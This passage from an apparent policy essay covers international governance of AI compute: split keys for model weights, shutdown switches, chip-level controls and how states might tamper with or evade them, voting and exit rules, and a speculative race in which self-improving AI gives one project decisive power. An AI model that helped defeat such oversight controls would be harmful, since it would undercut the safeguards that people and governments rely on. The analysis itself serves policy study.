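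Splitting the key protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the weights. The flexHEG design would partly address this, because the weights could leave a sealed device only in encrypted form, and only approved devices could decrypt them. Forethought's plan would presumably need something similar.

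Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches. The proposal does not settle whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop a project in which the United States decides all ordinary matters. Mistaken shutdowns would also be more likely. If each of nine governments had a 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly using its switch, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 9 per cent a year. Requiring two governments to act together would cut that to about 0.3 per cent.

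The switches would also have to work in a country that wanted to disable them. The host could block a stop signal by cutting the connection, so the switches would need to work by withholding permission, as in Petrie's design. The data centres abroad may be a more dependable safeguard. If the United States seized its half, the other founders would still have the rest, which would give them some bargaining power.

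### How ready the equipment is

Little shared technical control of chips and models exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how ready each one was as of April 2026. It gave shared control of training runs the lowest rating.

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres, or roughly estimating computation from electricity use | Deployable now |
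| Checking a chip's location with software | Near term |
| Counting computation on the chip, hardware off-switches, flexHEG statements | Needs research and development |
| Requiring several parties' keys to start a training run | Speculative, with no prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that a feature for counting computation on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. If chipmakers started now, enough chips would have the feature between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

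They could build on the H100, which already has counters for its operations and can prove which software it started with. But its makers designed these features to protect customers' data and find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to defeat them. When Ansari wrote, the chip's protected mode also did not support work spread over many chips, which frontier training requires.

American law may soon create demand for one of the simpler features. Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting illegal diversion. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), on-site audits or location checks could satisfy this requirement. Rehman argues that the audits should be at random times and the deadline much shorter. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but congressional leaders agreed in early December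 to attach it to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if Foster is right, finding a smuggled chip is much easier than putting it under the joint control of rival governments.

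### Who could escape the rules

The first gap is chips already in use, because companies cannot add new circuits to them and replacing them will take years. Petrie earlier proposed a quicker off-switch that would use the security hardware in existing chips, but he considers it easier to defeat physically. An agreement would therefore need a register of older chips and inspections of the sites that hold them.

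The host state also has physical possession of the equipment. Ansari expects a government with specialised laboratories to be able to break into individual chips, though breaking into thousands would be very expensive. He proposes judging the hardware by whether inspectors can detect tampering, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, rather than by whether tampering is impossible. That standard suits a compute limit, because breaking the limit takes many chips. It does less to protect a secret model, since breaking into a single device might be enough to steal the model, according to Aarne and Petrie.

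A bloc with its own chip factories can leave more openly by making chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen slowly enough for others to react. They suggest that the members could divide the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone, but Bloc B would then have to give up the independence it is paying for. Controls built into future American chips might also reach few data centres in China, because Eastland reports that Nvidia said in its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s there.

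China would also have good reason to distrust an American control device, and the United States would distrust a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design and having experts from both sides justify every choice in it. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart at random. Testing one in 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one faulty device if 1,000 were faulty, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 were.

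The worst failure would be if A found a flaw that let it remove the limit from all its chips at once, while B's and C's chips still enforced it. If changes to the rules needed all three signatures, A could also block any change that would let the others catch up. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make automatic enforcement unacceptable to major states. Under their alternative, the devices would only report what the chips had done and would not restrict them, so a government that discovered cheating could respond immediately with its own chips.

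Reports of this kind could help with the suspected data centre in Bloc B. B's devices could prove that no training run on them had exceeded the limit, without revealing anything about the site's military work. But this proof would cover only the chips inside those devices, so inspectors would still need to enter the building to check that it held no others.

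## What happens when power shifts or a bloc leaves

A bloc that can make its own chips can escape shared technical controls and can also leave the regime. Whether it stays after losing a vote depends on how much membership is worth to it compared with leaving.

Suppose membership is worth 30 units a year to Bloc A, mainly because of C's chipmaking machines and the other blocs' markets, and A expects 20 units a year outside. A will accept decisions that reduce the value of its membership by up to 10. If B and C lower the compute limit and A loses 8 units, A is left with 22 and stays. A few years later, A has learned to build some of the machines itself and expects 24 units outside. The same cut would now make A leave, even though the voting rule hasn't changed. B and C can foresee this, so they will ask for less, and their votes will give them less influence than the voting rule alone implies.

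### Acting outside the Security Council

Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, used game theory to study a superpower that bargains with other veto holders but can also act alone or with an ally. He found that having this option helps the superpower win agreements the others would otherwise veto, though usually not on the terms it likes best.

An example on the earlier policy scale, where 0 means no limit on training and 10 a full halt, shows why. A wants 2, B wants 5 and C wants 9. Suppose the policy in force is 8 and every bloc has a veto, so C can block any loosening. If A leaves, the policy falls to 1 for everyone, and leaving also harms A by the equivalent of three points. Since a policy of 1 is one point from A's ideal, its total loss would be four points, so it prefers leaving to any policy above 6. C would be eight points from its ideal if A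 left but only three at a policy of 6. C therefore gives up its veto and accepts 6, which is still four points from what A wants.

The bargain fails if C misjudges the threat. If C believes that A would lose more than five points by leaving, it will think A is bluffing and hold out for 8. A then leaves, and all three blocs do worse than they would have at 5.5. Voeten likewise found that doubts about whether a threat is credible can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

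Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied his argument to Syria. Russia and China had vetoed several resolutions on Syria. But in September 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes, Russia agreed to a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons and to put that plan before the Council.

Powerful states have another reason to work through such a body. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that a council whose members have varied interests gives foreign leaders and their publics information about a powerful state's intentions, which affects how much support that state gets. A bloc that left an AI regime would lose this way of showing that its demands served more than its own laboratories, though a government that believes its security is at stake may not give that loss much weight.

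### Why a rising bloc's promise is hard to believe

The blocs can allocate votes to reflect an existing difference in power, but a difference that is about to change is much harder to deal with. The bloc that expects to grow stronger would like to promise that it will keep today's bargain, and the other would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may act while it still can. This commitment problem is one of the explanations that Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives for why rational governments fight wars that leave them less to divide.

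Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out when this happens. Let the disputed prize be worth 1, let p be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, and let d be the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p) × (1 − d)

If it waits, the rising state's chance of winning grows by Δ. The rising state can then insist on at least what it could get by fighting, which leaves the declining state no more than

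1 − (p + Δ) × (1 − d)

When both governments care mostly about the long run, the declining state does better by fighting now if Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. Suppose the rival's current chance of winning, p, is 0.4 and d is 0.2. Fighting now is then worth 0.48 of the stakes to the declining state. If the rival's chance is going to rise by 0.2, waiting leaves the declining state up to 0.52, and peace holds. If it is going to rise by 0.3, waiting leaves at most 0.44, and fighting now looks better.

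Powell's general version covers any wasteful step that secures a share before power shifts. In an AI regime, a declining bloc might leave, cut off chip supplies or sabotage a data centre. The danger is greatest when power shifts quickly relative to what the blocs gain by staying in the agreement, so a more valuable regime can survive larger shifts.

A compute limit complicates this because compute is a source of future power. A bloc that accepts a lower limit today may be weaker in the next negotiation and have to concede again. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which states in this situation still avoid war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but may not if the balance shifts suddenly. This supports lowering a limit in steps instead of by a factor of ten at once, as Bloc C proposes in the first test.

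In Chadefaux's model in *Bargaining over power* (2011), power shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over whatever determines their power, as they do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Blocs that agree on a compute limit are negotiating in this way. The model assumes that each side has complete information, but blocs can count chips much more easily than they can observe a rival's improvements in training methods.

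### Could a short lead become a large one?

The size of the American lead over China depends on what one counts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "we are leading China, and all others".

By the figures cited earlier, the United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and those methods spread freely, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's result about a year and a half later.

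That is a rough conversion, not a measurement of the models. A Chinese laboratory would be closer behind than it suggests if it concentrated its chips on one training run, and an American one would be further ahead if it kept its methods secret. Rendall and his co-authors warn that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so governments are likely to disagree about who is stronger.

Even a lead of a few months might grow. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small initial lead in developing more capable AI could compound. The usual mechanism is AI that does AI research and so helps build its successor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers it plausible that the first project to reach superintelligence this way could automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army and stop everyone else from catching up. It calls this speculative and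 says the outcome depends on how fast the AI can improve, how long the improvement can continue and how little it relies on outside suppliers.

In such a case, a formal vote would mean little. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to work out how to avoid nuclear war.

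There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards and not connected to networks that an attacker could enter directly. Submarines are hard to find because the sea limits how far useful sound travels, however capable the listening system. A threatened state could also spread its launch authority more widely or build a system that fires automatically, though both would make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks such countermeasures would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead.

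These arguments are fairly convincing about the survival of the United States and China as states, but less reassuring about everything else. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country that lost the race could still defend its territory but might lose its ability to project force abroad, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a distant conflict. Nuclear weapons also make a rival's lead less frightening, which gives a declining bloc less reason to strike early, but they make it safer for either power to leave the AI regime.

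Fear of a decisive lead can matter even if such a lead is impossible. Patell and Guest think rivals might consider preventive war if they believed the United States was about to gain the power to destroy them. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they do not rule out preventive war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

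### How the IMF's votes fell behind

At the IMF, a fixed rule did not keep up with a slow shift in power. The Fund must review members' quotas at least every five years. In 2010 its members agreed to double the quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries. China's share would rise from about 4 to 6.4 per cent.

The package could not take effect without the United States, which had a veto over quota changes. The Obama administration supported the package, which left that veto intact, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect on 26 January 2016.

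Meanwhile China had built an alternative, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Xi proposed it in October 2013, and it opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF reform took effect. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain applied in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. They accepted modest influence there. Forethought puts Britain's share of the votes at about 3 per cent and the Netherlands' at about 1 per cent.

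The delay was probably only one cause. China also wanted to finance roads, railways and ports across Asia, and might have founded the bank even if Congress had acted at once. China stayed in the IMF while improving its outside option, as one would expect of a rising bloc that still gains something from membership. In an AI regime, the World AI Cooperation Organization could serve China in a similar way.

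### Exits and lapses

Members can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if they state which extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. They do not need other members to accept these reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect, after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, counting the notice that had already run in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The notice period gave other governments time to bargain in 1993, but it could not stop a country determined to leave.

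The Paris Agreement on climate change has a slower exit. It barred notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required another year's wait. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three years had passed, so he had to wait only one year. That same month, the United States gave the World Health Organization a year's notice of its withdrawal.

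New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, ended without either country withdrawing. It came into force in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Keeping binding limits after that date would have required a new treaty. American officials had complained for years that New START left out China, whose arsenal was growing. The rise of a third power can make a treaty between two leading powers outdated, and a two-member council on AI would face the same risk.

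### What each remedy does, and for whom

| Remedy | Bloc it favours | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reweighting of votes | The one growing fastest on the chosen measure | Blocs inflate the measure, or a small change removes a veto |
| Regular review conferences | Whoever likes the present rules, if changes need consensus | The members meet and change nothing |
| An interim agreement with an end date | The rising bloc, or the one with the best outside option | The rules lapse and nothing replaces them |
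| A long notice period for leaving | Those who would be left behind | The leaving bloc prepares during the wait, or ignores it |
| A deposit forfeited on leaving | Rich blocs, and whoever holds the deposit | The gain from leaving becomes far larger than the deposit |

With automatic reweighting, the IMF would not have had to wait five years for Congress. But even a small change in votes can end a veto. In the earlier example, A, B and C had 40, 35 and 25 votes, and a decision needed 61. Moving one vote from A to B would give B and C the 61 votes they need to pass a decision without A. A would therefore fight as hard to keep that vote as to keep the veto itself. The founders could avoid this by writing any veto separately into the treaty and letting the formula adjust only the other votes.

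Voting weights that adjust over time would need to be based on a measure that AI does not distort. Forethought prefers fixed weights for its project because advanced AI could let a country multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and so take control under one person, one vote. It concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. Limiting how much each bloc's share can change in a year would slow both problems but not solve them.

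Review conferences are the easiest remedy to agree on because they commit nobody to a result. An interim agreement puts more pressure on the members, and Forethought recommends one, arguing that people will design better rules later, with more experience and the help of advanced AI. Who gains from an interim agreement depends on which rules apply after it ends. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until the members agreed on permanent ones, and this suited the United States. If everything lapses, as with New START, the bloc best able to train frontier models alone has the advantage. It would be safer to let only the voting rule expire and keep the compute limit in force while the members negotiate a new voting rule, but a bloc that found the limit too strict would object to long negotiations.

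A notice period is most useful if inspections and limits continue until its last day. If Bloc A's planned run takes 72 days, as in the earlier example, a three-month notice period would give B and C 90 days' warning before A could lawfully start the run and more than five months before A had the finished model. A one-year period would give them much more warning, and in a democracy, the government that gave notice could be out of office before the year ended. But a long period would also alarm a bloc that worried about being trapped in a regime controlled by its rivals, so the leading bloc would probably want a short one.

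Deposits make leaving more expensive. In the example at the start of this section, after the cut, A would gain only two units a year by leaving, or 20 over ten years, so the prospect of losing a deposit of 25 would keep it in. But if a breakthrough raised A's outside option from 24 to 100, it would gain 78 units in the first year alone. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI brings enormous growth, deposits that look very large today may seem trivial later.

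Chips kept in other members' territory would hold their value as a deposit better than money, because a bloc that left would need chips most. Brundage suggests a related penalty, in which a country that withdraws from inspections loses access to new chips and the others might be able to switch off the chips it already has. This would hurt countries that buy chips much more than countries that make them. China would have little reason to accept it unless the United States deposited something that China could withhold. China's rare-earth minerals might serve that purpose, but only until American buyers found other suppliers.

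### Promises that depend on politics at home

The US Senate's two-thirds rule, which kept the country out of the law of the sea treaty, has blocked other agreements too. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, although President Clinton had been the first leader to sign it. But it approved New START with Russia in 2010 by 71 to 26, so a treaty with a rival can pass.

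A US president can make a political agreement without Senate approval, but a successor can leave it just as easily. The Obama administration accepted the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a political agreement, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. An AI agreement approved by the Senate would reassure Beijing more, but it wouldn't guarantee that the US would stay in, since presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties.

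If an agreement covers powers that EU member states have kept, such as defence, their national parliaments may have to ratify it as well as the EU itself. China's leaders face less opposition in ratifying a treaty, but that also means fewer people at home could stop them from abandoning it.

A difficult legislature can help a negotiator. American officials can tell the other blocs that the Senate will never accept more than a weak limit, and the others may believe them because it is probably true. But the others will also remember the seabed agreement, so they will hesitate to make concessions before the Senate votes.

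Changes of government make long-term promises less reliable. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A signal may convince rivals that one leader has peaceful intentions, but they may learn little from it about the next leader's intentions, or about the same leader's after AI has given the country overwhelming power. Patell and Guest also argue that because rivals are uncertain whether a decisive lead is possible and whether it would last, a promise may need to hold only until the situation changes. That makes a firm five-year commitment more useful than a vague permanent one.

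Private companies hold most of the technology, and a government can promise only what it can make them do. Patell and Guest expect rivals to treat the companies and their government as one actor anyway. They cite research on Chinese military analysts, who saw it as a sign of American state power when DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory, succeeded at the board game Go. The US government has also given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI defence awards worth up to $200 million each.

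Forethought expects a government to take control if one of its companies seems close to AGI, because the government has far more force and can monitor the company. It expects the takeover to be hasty and to happen without other countries' involvement. The other blocs would then be dealing with a different party from the one they had bargained with. A treaty could require each government to pass the law that binds its companies before the treaty takes effect, and state that the same limits apply if the government later takes over the laboratories.
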